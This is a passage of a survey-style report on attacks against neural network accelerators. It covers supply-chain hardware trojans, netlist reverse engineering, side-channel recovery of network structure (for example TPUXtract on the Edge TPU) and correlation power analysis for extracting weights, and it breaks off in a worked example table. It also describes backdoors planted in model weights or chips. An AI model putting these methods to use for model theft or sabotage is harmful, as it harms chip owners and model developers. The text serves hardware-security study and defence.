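# Reverse engineering and hardware backdoors in neural network accelerators

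## What is a neural network accelerator, and who can examine or alter it?

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or a block within a larger chip, that runs the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplication and addition, quickly and with little power. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights. Running the trained network on new inputs is called inference.

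Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a well-documented example. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2013 projection that Google would have to double its datacentres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google's engineers designed, built and deployed the custom chip in 15 months. On Google's own workloads, it ran inference about 15 to 30 times faster than the server processors and graphics chips of the time.

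These chips attract attackers because of the weights, inputs and outputs they handle. A copy of the weights is nearly a copy of the model, and *SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of attacks on neural network hardware, cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The inputs may be medical scans, and the outputs may be used to steer a car. The company that depends on the chip often did not design it and cannot easily inspect its internals.

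### How the chip runs one layer

The first TPU stores a network's weights in 8 GiB of DRAM, ordinary computer memory outside the chip. To compute a layer, it moves the weights through a small on-chip queue into a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-and-add units, and the layer's inputs enter the grid from the side, from a 24 MiB buffer on the chip. Accumulators below the grid collect the totals, a separate unit applies the neuron's activation function to them, and the results return to the buffer as inputs to the next layer. After the last layer, the chip writes the output to the memory of the host, the server that sends it instructions.

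The grid's basic operation is the dot product, which multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products. Each unit multiplies one pair, adds the product to the total from its neighbour, and passes the new total on. For a neuron with weights 2, −1 and 3 and inputs 4, 5 and 1, the products are 8, −5 and 3, so the running total goes from 8 to 3 to 6.

| Unit | Weight | Input | Product | Partial sum |
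|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 | −5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The running totals in the last column are called partial sums. A common choice for the neuron's function is ReLU, max(0, value), which leaves the 6 unchanged.

Someone who knows the inputs and can observe the partial sums can work out the weights. If an input of 1 raises the sum from 3 to 6, for example, the weight is 3. Someone who can change a weight can also change the outcome. Replacing that 3 with −3 makes the last partial sum 0, so the neuron contributes nothing to the next layer. The partial sums are hard to observe, though. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, each unit passes its result directly to the next, without any memory access during the multiplication. The partial sums therefore stay inside the chip, and someone who watches only the memory can't see them.

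The TPU 8i, Google's newest chip for serving models, has 288 GB of main memory, 750 times its 384 MB of fast on-chip memory (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). A large model's weights don't fit in the fast memory, so the chip must load them piece by piece from main memory, and an attacker can try to read or alter them on the way.

Designers also use quantization, which replaces the floating-point numbers of training with narrower ones, often 8-bit integers, by rounding each weight to the nearest step on a fixed scale. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.7372 becomes the integer 74. According to Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and the savings on addition are larger still. The TPU 8t, Google's companion chip for training, handles 4-bit floating-point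 numbers directly, which doubles the throughput of its multiplication units. Narrower numbers also make weights easier for an attacker to guess, because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values and a 4-bit weight has only 16.

Parallelism makes an accelerator's power use harder for an attacker to interpret. The first TPU's grid has 65,536 units working at once, so a power measurement combines many products. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, count this as an obstacle to attackers, along with the rigid schedule of most accelerators. Each operation takes a fixed number of clock cycles, so timing reveals little beyond how long a whole layer took.

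Much of the attack literature nonetheless concerns simpler machines. Potluri and Koushanfar classified published attacks and defences and found that about 64% dealt with hardware that computes serially, while accelerators on the market mostly compute in parallel. A result from a small microcontroller is weak evidence about a datacentre chip until someone reproduces it on one.

### GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs

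Every TPU is an ASIC, a chip whose circuit is fixed at manufacture. A GPU, the graphics processor used to train most neural networks, also has a fixed circuit but is more general-purpose. According to Google Cloud, a modern GPU has 2,500 to 5,000 arithmetic units, which read their operands from registers or shared memory for every calculation. An FPGA is a chip whose circuit the user configures after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream.

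The type of chip affects who can alter the accelerator. Anyone who can replace an FPGA's bitstream can rebuild the accelerator on it, while changing an ASIC's logic requires access before or during manufacture. The FPGA's manufacturer doesn't need to see the accelerator design, because the design is loaded after the chip is made. Lee and colleagues note that when several users rent space on one FPGA in the cloud, one user's circuit can monitor or disturb another's.

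### From licensed design to deployed chip

Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, examine what a dishonest party could do at each stage of a chip's supply chain. The chain often starts with an IP core, a ready-made circuit design that one company licenses to another, typically as text in a hardware description language. The vendor can hide something in its own core but has no direct access to the rest of the chip. The study rates this threat as low if the buyer's own workplace is trustworthy. That rating fits a minor component better than an accelerator, because the licensed core may be the entire accelerator, as Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evil from Within*. In that case, the vendor controls the circuit that handles the weights.

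The company designing the chip joins such cores to its own description of the circuit. Its engineers can read and change all of it, and so can the design software, which usually comes from outside suppliers. That software turns the description into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, which fixes where every transistor and wire goes. Many companies hand these steps to an external design house, which receives the whole description or netlist in editable form. The design house usually also adds test circuits that give access to the chip's internal signals. Manufacturers often lock or destroy these circuits after testing.

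The layout then goes to the foundry, the factory that manufactures the chip. Its staff can alter the layout or, more subtly, change the electrical properties of existing transistors without adding any. But a layout describes only geometric shapes, so an attacker would have to reconstruct part of the netlist to find the circuitry that handles weights.

After that the silicon is fixed, but an assembly plant can still add a foreign component or an antenna to the package. The equipment maker that integrates or resells the chip can replace it with a doctored one. The end user can take the device apart and read what is in it, but can't redesign the circuit unless it is an FPGA. Maintenance staff can also have access. Warnecke and colleagues give the example of an attacker who reaches a car's neural network accelerator during a routine inspection.

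Many of these parties have access to Google's newest TPUs. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC apparently makes the compute dies, Broadcom reportedly co-designed the training chip, and MediaTek reportedly leads on the serving chip. The packages also contain stacks of memory and a separate die for input and output. Broadcom's access will continue because it has agreed to develop and supply Google's custom AI chips through 2031, as Reuters reported in *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026). Such access is normal in the industry and is not evidence of tampering.

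Sisejkovic and colleagues score each stage for effort and impact. Effort is E = κ/τ. Here κ rates the reverse engineering an attacker must do, from 1 for a readable circuit description to 5 for a finished device. The value of τ is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an untrusted one. Impact is I = τ·δ, where δ is 2 for direct access to the design and 1 without it. An outside design house with the readable description scores E = 1/2 = 0.5 and I = 2 × 2 = 4. At the foundry, κ is 3 for a layout, so the effort rises to 1.5 and the impact stays at 4. An infected core bought by a trusted designer scores 1 for both.

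These values were assigned rather than measured, and the impact score leaves out what the chip will be used for, which surely determines most of the impact. The ordering is still plausible, because design houses and foundries hold the complete design while it can still be changed. *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), drew on experiments and published research and found broader exposure, with openings for manipulation at almost every stage of development and production.

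### Trojans, bugs and reverse engineering

A hardware trojan is circuitry that someone has secretly added or changed in a chip to serve an attacker. Sisejkovic and colleagues also count removed circuitry. A trojan normally has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the input or internal condition that activates the trojan, such as a rare data value, a counter reaching a certain number or a temperature. The payload is what the trojan does once activated, such as leaking a secret, corrupting a result or stopping the chip. A rare trigger keeps the trojan inactive during factory testing.

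A trojan is a flaw someone inserted on purpose, so examining a circuit may not reveal whether a flaw is a trojan or a bug. Mell and Bojanova (2024) describe 98 ways in which hardware weaknesses can lead to security failures without sabotage. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested the module that receives configuration commands in NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. In simulation, they sent it 31 requests. The module accepted all of them without checking the sender's privileges, and 30 reached the internal units behind it. Whether this is dangerous depends on what surrounds the module in a finished chip, and nothing about it suggests malice. The same circuit would count as a trojan if a designer had left out the check on purpose to let an accomplice in.

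Reverse engineering means recovering all or part of a design from a product or a lower-level description, without the owner's specification. A thief does it to copy the chip or the network running on it, and an inspector can do it to look for trojans. A saboteur may also need it, and Sisejkovic and colleagues classify trojans by whether they require it. Inserting a gate that inverts an arbitrary wire requires no understanding of the chip, but the effects are unpredictable and may never be useful to the saboteur. The saboteur must find the right circuit before adding a trojan that halts a particular processor on a particular sequence of instructions.

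Warnecke and colleagues observe that factories usually make an accelerator before the model it will run exists, so a saboteur could know the whole circuit and still not know which weights to attack.

Several parties may therefore have to cooperate. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a scenario in which an insider leaks the chip's purpose, a design house inserts the trojan, an assembly plant fits an antenna, and an employee of the customer installs the chip in the chosen aircraft. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score the threats from such alliances. Warnecke and colleagues think one rogue party is often enough to plant a trojan, although their own attack also needs someone to access the device after deployment.

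### Where an attacker can stand

Security engineers usually ask whether secrets stay secret (confidentiality), whether data and answers stay correct (integrity) and whether the service keeps running (availability). Lee and colleagues sort attacks on accelerators by how much of the hardware the owner can still trust.

An attacker outside the chip can reach the external memory and the wires connecting it to the chip, but not the circuits inside. They may be able to read weights from the memory or watch the traffic on the wires. Even the pattern of memory addresses reveals information through a side channel, meaning a leak through power use, electromagnetic emission, timing or memory traffic. The attacker may also change stored bits, so this access threatens both confidentiality and integrity.

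Newer designs that put the memory in the same package as the processor leave no exposed wires between them to probe, and some analyses now treat such memory as part of the trusted chip. But the link to the host is still exposed. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites an attack that used physical access to extract entire models from unencrypted traffic between a server and its GPU.

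Measuring or disturbing the chip usually requires physical access, though shared FPGAs and power-monitoring software have let researchers do it remotely. To measure the chip, an attacker records side-channel signals while it computes; each recording is called a trace. Disturbing the chip's clock or power supply to cause errors is a form of fault injection. An attacker with laboratory equipment can also strip the chip layer by layer and photograph its circuit. The main concerns are confidentiality and integrity, since anyone who holds a device can already make it unavailable by switching it off.

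An attacker inside the supply chain can insert a trojan that leaks secrets, falsifies results or drains a battery until the device stops. Owners defending against outsiders assume that the manufactured chip matches its design, and a trojan undermines that assumption.

An attacker may not need any of these positions if the host is badly protected. Someone with full control of the server could read the data on its way to the accelerator.

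Attacks also depend on how much the attacker knows about the network. With black-box access, the attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. White-box access means full knowledge of its architecture and weights, and grey-box access covers everything in between. An attack that assumes white-box access may seriously threaten the network's answers, but it cannot be a way to steal the weights, because the attacker already has them.

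### Backdoors in the weights and backdoors in the chip

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a specific trigger is present. A traffic-sign network with a backdoor might classify stop signs correctly unless a certain pattern appears on them. Most research places the backdoor in the model. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training process. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists this attack as a violation of integrity.

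A backdoor of that sort is stored in the model's weights, so it is copied along with the weight file and works on any chip that runs the model faithfully. Defenders can at least examine the file, and if they have a trustworthy original, they can detect any later change by comparing the two.

A backdoor in the chip can corrupt a model's output even when the model file is clean. If the third weight in the earlier example is stored as 3 and a trojan substitutes −3 as the number enters the grid, the neuron's output drops from 6 to 0, but the stored weight is still 3. The same file gives the right answer on a chip without the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues stress that cryptographic checks on the model cannot detect such a substitution, because the model outside the accelerator never changes.

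An attacker can also split a backdoor between the model and the hardware. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes an altered model that does the heavy computation, while two small hardware trojans detect the trigger and force the wrong answer.

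## What can someone holding the device learn about its circuit and the network's structure?

An attacker usually needs some knowledge of how an accelerator works to steal a model from it or to put a trojan where it will be useful. Someone who has the device for long enough can photograph its circuit, try to decrypt the files that describe the circuit, or take measurements while the device runs. Measurements can also reveal the structure of the network on the chip, meaning the number, types and sizes of its layers.

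### From photographs to a netlist

A chip is a stack of thin layers. The transistors are in the silicon at the bottom, and above them are several layers of metal wiring, with vertical connections between layers. To copy the design, an analyst takes the chip out of its package, removes one layer at a time and photographs each surface. Modern chips require an electron microscope because their smallest features are too fine for visible light to resolve. Software joins the pictures of each layer into one map and aligns the maps so the analyst can follow a wire from one layer to the next.

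Designers build most digital logic from a library of standard cells, small ready-made arrangements of transistors that each perform one function. Every copy of a cell looks the same, which makes gates easier to recognise. Once the analyst has worked out what a cell does, software can find its copies and trace which outputs connect to which inputs, producing a netlist. Recovering the netlist destroys the chip, and one misread connection can change the recovered logic, so it helps to have several chips.

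The analyst still has to interpret the netlist, because the photographs do not show the designers' names for its parts. Suppose two gates share the same two inputs. One outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and the other outputs 1 only if both are. Together they add two one-bit numbers, with the first gate giving the sum digit and the second giving the carry. With a little more logic, chains of such pairs add longer numbers, and rows of adders make a multiplier. The analyst works up in this way from gates to arithmetic units, and then to blocks with a recognisable purpose.

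Accelerators are probably easier to reverse engineer than most chips because so much of their circuitry repeats. In the first TPU, an analyst who understands one multiply-and-add unit understands most of the grid. The control logic, which determines what enters the grid and when, doesn't repeat in this way.

Photographs show the chip's circuit but not the network it runs. Weights that the chip loads from external memory leave no mark in the metal. On an FPGA, photographs don't show the accelerator either, because its design is in the bitstream. They show only the grid of configurable blocks that every chip of that model contains.

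Some accelerators can be studied without photographs because their designs are open source. NVIDIA's accelerator design is one example, and Rutledge (2025) announced in *Coral NPU* that Google's newer platform for small devices is also open source. An attacker who targets a chip built from such a design can begin by reading the documentation.

### When encryption hides the design

Vendors often encrypt the IP cores they license to customers. But the customer's design software has to decrypt a core to fit it into a larger chip, so the means of decryption are on a computer the vendor doesn't control.

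Warnecke and colleagues worked with the DPU (deep learning processing unit), an encrypted commercial accelerator core that AMD's Xilinx business supplies for its FPGAs. The encryption standard that protects the core is vulnerable to key extraction and to oracle attacks, in which an attacker sends altered ciphertext to software that holds the key and learns from how the software responds. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that an attacker could recover the protected design, reverse engineer it, change it and encrypt it again. Re-encryption makes the attack useful for sabotage as well as theft, because the altered core can be passed on in the form that customers expect.

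Someone holding an FPGA can also attack its encrypted bitstreams by measuring the device's power use while it decrypts them with a key stored on the chip. *Side-Channel Analysis of the Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ Encryption Engine* (Hettwer, Leger and colleagues, 2021) recounts how an earlier team used such measurements against two older Xilinx families, Virtex-4 and Virtex-5. The team first worked out how the decryption circuit was organised. It then used correlation power analysis (CPA), which tries every possible value for a piece of the key, predicts the power use each would cause and keeps the value whose predictions best fit the measurements.

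The team guessed 32 bits of the key at a time, using graphics cards to test the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. They later reduced the number of guesses to 256 by holding parts of the encrypted data constant. The information leaked from the circuit that ran the cipher, AES with a 256-bit key, and the cipher itself remained sound.

Some FPGA designs include sensors that detect tampering and trigger the erasure of secrets. Ruhr University Bochum (2025) reported that these sensors often react too slowly to an abrupt drop in the supply voltage to raise the alarm. The data then stay on the chip, and an attacker has time to read them with specialised equipment, for example by using a laser to image the states of the chip's logic. The researchers bypassed the alarm system of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, running on an FPGA. They reported the problem to the manufacturers AMD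 and Microchip and proposed a remedy. The attack targeted stored secrets such as authentication keys rather than an accelerator, but a single key is often all that protects the design on an FPGA.

### Measuring the circuit while it runs

An attacker may not need to break the encryption, because they can learn part of the circuit's organisation from a working device.

Most of the networks in this research process images and consist largely of convolution layers. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image and computes a dot product at each position. The stride is how many pixels the filter moves each time, and padding is a border of extra values around the image. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue). A layer with 16 filters produces an output with 16 channels, one for each filter.

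An accelerator splits this computation into steps, following a schedule that determines which channels and pixels it processes together and in what order. Gongye, Luo, Xu and Fei recovered much of this schedule from an encrypted DPU by measuring its electromagnetic emissions, in a study presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The DPU ran in the programmable part of a Xilinx chip, and the chip's ordinary processor cores sent it the network's layers one after another.

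In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) report that the measurements revealed how the DPU divides its input, how many channels and pixels it processes in parallel, and how it assigns channels to parts of the hardware. Data affect a trace only while the chip is using them, so an attacker who changes one pixel and sees when the trace changes can infer when the chip processes that pixel and what else it processes at the same time.

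An attacker who doesn't know how many input channels the accelerator handles at once can't tell which values contribute to any point in the trace. For example, if a layer has 16 input channels and the accelerator handles eight at a time, it makes two passes, and every measurement in the first pass mixes contributions from channels 1 to 8.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) note in *TPUXtract* that the DPU study did not recover padding, strides or activation functions, and that it obtained weights only for the first two layers. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, that the study recovered the hardware architecture, the number and types of layers and the kernel sizes, and that the attacker knew the inputs. Nobody could manufacture a DPU from a schedule, which contains much less information than a netlist.

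This information is still enough to prepare other attacks. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the images a network is processing. The attacker must know the accelerator's scheduling and parallelism, and the paper cites the DPU study as evidence that an attacker can learn these even from an encrypted design. A Georgia Tech thesis, *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware*, presents an attack called SNATCH, which uses electromagnetic traces to identify the architecture of a network on the DPU. The attacker first records traces from known cases in a profiling stage.

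Lomet and colleagues applied profiling to the circuit itself. They targeted an accelerator generated by FINN, a framework that gives each layer of a network its own circuitry so that all the layers work at once on different inputs. A designer who uses FINN chooses the quantization and the folding, which sets how many processing elements share a layer's work. The researchers wanted to recover both choices from power traces.

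Researchers built eight versions of an accelerator for a five-layer network that reads handwritten digits, combining four degrees of parallelism (1, 2, 4 and 8) with 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. They used a sensor circuit on the same FPGA to record 800 traces of each version's power activity, and held back 1,280 of the 6,400 traces for testing. The accelerator's activity repeats, more often in more parallel designs. This pattern is present in a single trace but can't be seen by eye.

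Each trace contained about 129,000 samples. Principal component analysis condensed these to between 12 and 40 numbers that captured the main differences between traces. Two classifiers then compared the numbers with labelled examples, one to identify the folding and the other the quantization.

The paper's abstract reports more than 95% accuracy in 337 milliseconds, and full recovery of the settings in 421 milliseconds with four averaged traces. In the detailed results, however, 337 milliseconds is the time for a simple classifier that was right 91.84% of the time. A random forest took 421 milliseconds and reached 96.7% from a single trace. With four averaged traces, it took 790 milliseconds and reached 99.96%. None of these times include recording the traces. Folding was easier to recover than quantization, which the simple classifier got right only 65.9% of the time on the least parallel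 4-bit version, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The attacker in this experiment knew the framework, the network and every possible configuration, and had a sensor on the same FPGA, synchronised with the accelerator's clock. The attacker did not see the network's inputs or outputs, and the board's processor ran Linux throughout, which added noise. These conditions are more realistic than those in earlier work, but the attack only had to identify which of eight known configurations was in use. All the layers also shared the same settings, which need not be true of a real design. Given a ninth configuration, the classifiers would have returned one of the known settings, and the researchers acknowledge that recovering unknown ones may take additional work.

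### Reading the network's structure from memory traffic

The network's structure also leaks when the chip keeps its data in external memory. Encryption hides the data, but not the addresses or whether each access is a read or a write, because the memory needs both to work. Someone who probes the wires can record them. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, explain how much that record reveals.

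Suppose a chip stores each number in one byte. It reads 5,000 bytes from one region of memory and 288 bytes from another, then writes 576 bytes to a third. Later it starts to read those 576 bytes. Since the output of one layer is the input to the next, a read from an address the chip recently wrote to marks the start of a new layer. The chip never writes to the 288-byte region, so that region holds weights. Arrays normally occupy consecutive addresses, so an observer can work out the sizes of the layer's input, weights and output without decrypting anything.

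Sizes alone don't settle the layer's shape. The width of a convolution layer's output depends on the input width X, the filter width R, the padding P and the stride S:

output width = (X − R + 2P) / S + 1

If the 5,000-byte input is an image 25 pixels wide and 25 high with eight channels, at least two different layers would produce exactly the traffic above.

| | Layer with small filters | Layer with one large filter |
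|---|---|---|
| Filters | four, 3 × 3 | one, 6 × 6 |
| Stride and padding | 2 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Output width | (25 − 3) / 2 + 1 = 12 | (25 − 6 + 4) / 1 + 1 = 24 |
| Weights | 3 × 3 × 8 × 4 = 288 | 6 × 6 × 8 × 1 = 288 |
| Output size | 12 × 12 × 4 = 576 | 24 × 24 × 1 = 576 |
| Multiplications | 576 × 72 = 41,472 | 576 × 288 = 165,888 |

The last row shows how to tell them apart. Running time is roughly proportional to the number of multiplications, so the layer with the large filter should take about four times as long, and an observer can rule one of them out by measuring the running time.

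Hua and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2018 against an accelerator on an FPGA. They inferred sizes from the memory traffic and discarded every candidate structure whose number of multiplications did not match the running time. Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker can then train each remaining candidate briefly and drop those that learn poorly. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, 24 possible structures remained, few enough for an attacker with training data to try them all, though the correct one was still not identified. Hua and colleagues also found that chips that save memory by not storing zeros leak some information about the weights.

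Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, argue that so many candidate architectures remain because Hua and colleagues examined only transfers between main memory and the chip. Dataflow accelerators reuse data internally to save energy, and the pattern of reuse depends on the numbers that external traffic leaves ambiguous.

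One of their examples has four processing elements, each computing one output value, and a filter two pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time (a stride of 1). In the first cycle the elements use inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the second they need inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5. Neighbouring elements can pass on three of these, so the chip reads only one new value. If the stride were 2, the elements would start with inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 and then need 2, 4, 6 and 8. No element would already hold any of these, so the chip would have to read all four. The number of reads per cycle therefore helps reveal the stride.

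With such clues, Weerasena and Mishra recovered the structures of four well-known image networks: LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2. They had to assume typical settings for pooling layers, which shrink an image by summarising small patches of it. They worked with generic versions of two common accelerator layouts, not a particular product. Their better result also depends on the traffic between an accelerator's buffer and its processing elements, which is harder to observe than the wires to external memory.

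An attacker cannot always read a network's memory traffic from outside the chip. The FINN accelerator in Lomet and colleagues' experiment kept all its weights on the chip, so only inputs and outputs crossed to external memory. The in-package memory of the newest datacentre chips is also hard to probe. The method remains relevant to cheaper devices with separate memory chips, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, still cites memory access patterns as a way to reverse engineer encrypted models.

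### From microcontrollers to Google's Edge TPU

CSI-NN (Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek, 2019) was an early demonstration that electromagnetic traces can reveal both a network's structure and its weights. It targeted two microcontrollers, small general-purpose processors that perform one operation after another. The layers therefore appear in sequence in the trace, and an observer can often count them. How long a layer takes indicates how many neurons it has. Activation functions also differ in timing, though two common ones, sigmoid and tanh, take about equally long. Later researchers distinguished those two by their power use.

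The CSI-NN attacker knew the inputs and recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights of simple fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Kurian and colleagues point out that the study recovered the weights of convolutional networks but not their kernel sizes, strides or padding. They add that it did not extract biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums, and that it failed to recover weights on the more capable 32-bit microcontroller.

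Counting layers by eye often fails on parallel hardware. In TPUXtract, Kurian and colleagues attacked one such chip, Google's Edge TPU. This small ASIC for devices like cameras performs four trillion operations per second on about two watts. Google has not published its internal design or instruction set, and the researchers had to work out even its clock frequency, 500 MHz, from its emissions.

Earlier attacks trained a classifier in advance on traces from many networks. This works poorly on a network the classifier has never seen, because a layer's trace depends on all the layers before it, which determine the size of its input. Kurian and colleagues counted 5,528 plausible configurations for a single layer. Two consecutive layers therefore have about 30 million combinations, and a deep network has too many to record.

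The attack recovers the network one layer at a time. The attacker records a trace of the unknown network, then runs every plausible first layer on the same kind of device and records those traces too. The attacker keeps the configuration whose trace correlates best with the beginning of the unknown trace, tries every plausible second layer after it, and continues until the trace ends. A network with 28 layers therefore requires 28 searches of about 5,500 configurations each, instead of a single search of 5,528²⁸ configurations.

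On 18 networks that people use in practice, the method identified 99.91% of the settings on average and recovered 14 of the networks without an error. The mistakes were small. In MobileNet V2, for example, it identified a layer of 965 neurons as having 963. Each layer took about three hours, almost all of it spent generating and recording the comparison traces. At that rate, the 28-layer MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days, and the largest network tested, with 242 layers, would take a month.

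The attacker is assumed to have physical access to the device during inference, to know which software prepares models for the chip, and to be able to run their own models on the device and send inputs of the right size to the unknown network. They don't need to see the network's outputs or know anything about the chip's internals.

Kurian and colleagues also assumed that the attacker correctly guesses how the layers are connected. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier ones. The trace shows that such a layer exists, but not where its second input comes from. For layers that add their inputs, the researchers found that they could identify the source by setting an earlier layer's weights to zero and watching for a drop in activity. An attacker would need a separate way to do that to the victim's network, perhaps fault injection, and the researchers did not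 attempt it. This method does not work for layers that join their inputs end to end. The 99.91% figure therefore covers the layers but not all the connections between them, although a wrong guess about a connection does not prevent later layers from being identified.

TPUXtract worked on a commercial ASIC with thousands of parallel operations, and on networks with dozens or hundreds of layers. It recovered no weights, whereas CSI-NN did so on much simpler processors. All 18 networks were for computer vision, and the search did not include the attention layers that large language models depend on. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used electromagnetic measurements on the same chip to recover a network's inputs. They argue that easy physical access to such devices enables attacks that are not feasible in a datacentre.

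### Why weights usually come after circuit and structure

All the weight-recovery attacks that Horváth and colleagues surveyed either extract the network's architecture first or assume that the attacker already has it. The attacker needs the architecture because these attacks involve guessing a weight, predicting a number that the chip would compute if the guess were right, and checking whether the traces fit the prediction. To predict that number, the attacker has to know what the chip computes and when.

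For the neuron with the products 8, −5 and 3, a chip that adds them one at a time holds the running totals 8, 3 and 6, while a chip with three multipliers that adds them in a single step holds only the 6. An attacker who looks for the effect of a stored total of 8 or 3 on the second chip will find nothing, however good the measurements, because the chip never computes those totals. Parallel circuits also add noise. For these reasons, Lomet and colleagues treat the hardware architecture as the basis for every later step. The number format also matters, because the same weight has a different pattern of bits in a 4-bit accelerator than in a 6-bit one.

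The network's structure determines which weight is multiplied by which input. If an attacker mistakes a layer with four 3 × 3 filters for one with a single 6 × 6 filter, they will test their guesses about the weights against the wrong pixels.

Such errors are a real possibility because most attacks shorten the search by assuming that networks are conventional, typically considering only square kernels, strides of 1 or 2 and four activation functions. Horváth and colleagues tested the assumption of square kernels on a commercial Xilinx accelerator. A 1 × 4 kernel and a 2 × 2 kernel, applied to an image 224 pixels square, produced traces that looked almost the same. By their formula, the two layers need 198,016 and 198,916 multiplications, a difference of less than half a percent, but a slight difference in timing still distinguished the kernels. They could also distinguish a 3 × 4 kernel from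 a 4 × 3 kernel on a smaller image, where the number of multiplications is identical. An attacker can therefore avoid the error by including unusual shapes in the search, though the search then takes longer.

The usual order shows in what researchers now assume an attacker knows. The image-recovery attack on shared FPGAs starts from a known circuit. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence for the weights on the Edge TPU, assumes the attacker already knows the network's structure.

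But an attacker can sometimes skip reverse engineering the circuit. In TPUXtract, the attacker never learned how the Edge TPU works inside. They had a device on which they could run any network they chose, so they could measure its traces instead of predicting them with a model of the circuit. This is enough to find the network's structure, because a few thousand comparisons cover a layer. The same method would not directly recover a layer's weights, which can have far too many combinations to compare, so a thief needs a way to test them one or a few at a time.

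Some attackers need to learn only the network's structure, not its weights. Many deployed networks use standard architectures, and Horváth and colleagues point out that an attacker who has identified one may be able to download published weights for it and use the result as a substitute for the original.

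## Can the network's weights be recovered?

An attacker who knows a network's structure can try to recover its weights from side-channel measurements, usually one weight at a time. Researchers have recovered individual weights from microcontrollers, FPGAs and GPUs. But Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues know of no such attack that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth (*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 2026). Two other methods copy data from the chip's test circuitry or the host's memory instead of measuring side channels.

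### Guessing one weight at a time

Most of these attacks use correlation power analysis (CPA), in which an attacker guesses part of a cryptographic key and keeps the guess whose predicted power use best fits the measurements. Here the attacker guesses a weight instead, and can measure either power use or electromagnetic emissions.

CPA suits neural networks because a chip usually can't compute a long dot product in one step. It builds up the result through partial sums:

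z(i+1) = w(i) × x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

Here w(i) is a weight, x(i) is its input and z(i) is the total so far. An attacker who knows the inputs and has already recovered the earlier weights can calculate z(i), so only w(i) is unknown. Recovering the nine 8-bit weights of a 3 × 3 filter one at a time, in order, therefore takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, whereas guessing all nine together would take 256⁹, or almost 5 × 10²¹.

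The attacker also needs a rule that links values to power use. The Hamming-weight model assumes that power rises with the number of 1s in a value's binary form. This model often fits values travelling along a set of wires. The Hamming-distance model assumes that power rises with the number of bits that change when a new value overwrites an old one. It suits the register that holds a partial sum, because a register uses power when its bits flip. When the partial sum goes from 3 (binary 011) to 6 (110), the first and last bits change, so the Hamming distance is 2.

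Pearson's correlation coefficient then measures how well a guess fits:

ρ = Σ(H − H̄)(P − P̄) / √(Σ(H − H̄)² × Σ(P − P̄)²)

H is the predicted number of bit flips for each input, P is the measured power, and H̄ and P̄ are their averages. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 1 means that H and P rise and fall together. The attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit flip uses, because neither the scale of the measurements nor a constant background affects the coefficient.

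The neuron from the earlier example has weights 2, −1 and 3. Suppose the attacker has recovered the first two weights and keeps the first two inputs at 4 and 5. The register then always holds 8 − 5 = 3 when the third product arrives. The attacker sends 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the third input, measures the power each time, and considers three candidates for the third weight.

| Third input | New total and bit flips if weight is 1 | If weight is 2 | If weight is 3 | Measured power |
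|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (3 flips) | 5 (2 flips) | 6 (2 flips) | 24 |
| 2 | 5 (2 flips) | 7 (1 flip) | 9 (2 flips) | 18 |
| 3 | 6 (2 flips) | 9 (2 flips) | 12 (4 flips) | 39 |
| 4 | 7 (1 flip) | 11 (1 flip) | 15 (2 flips) | 19 |
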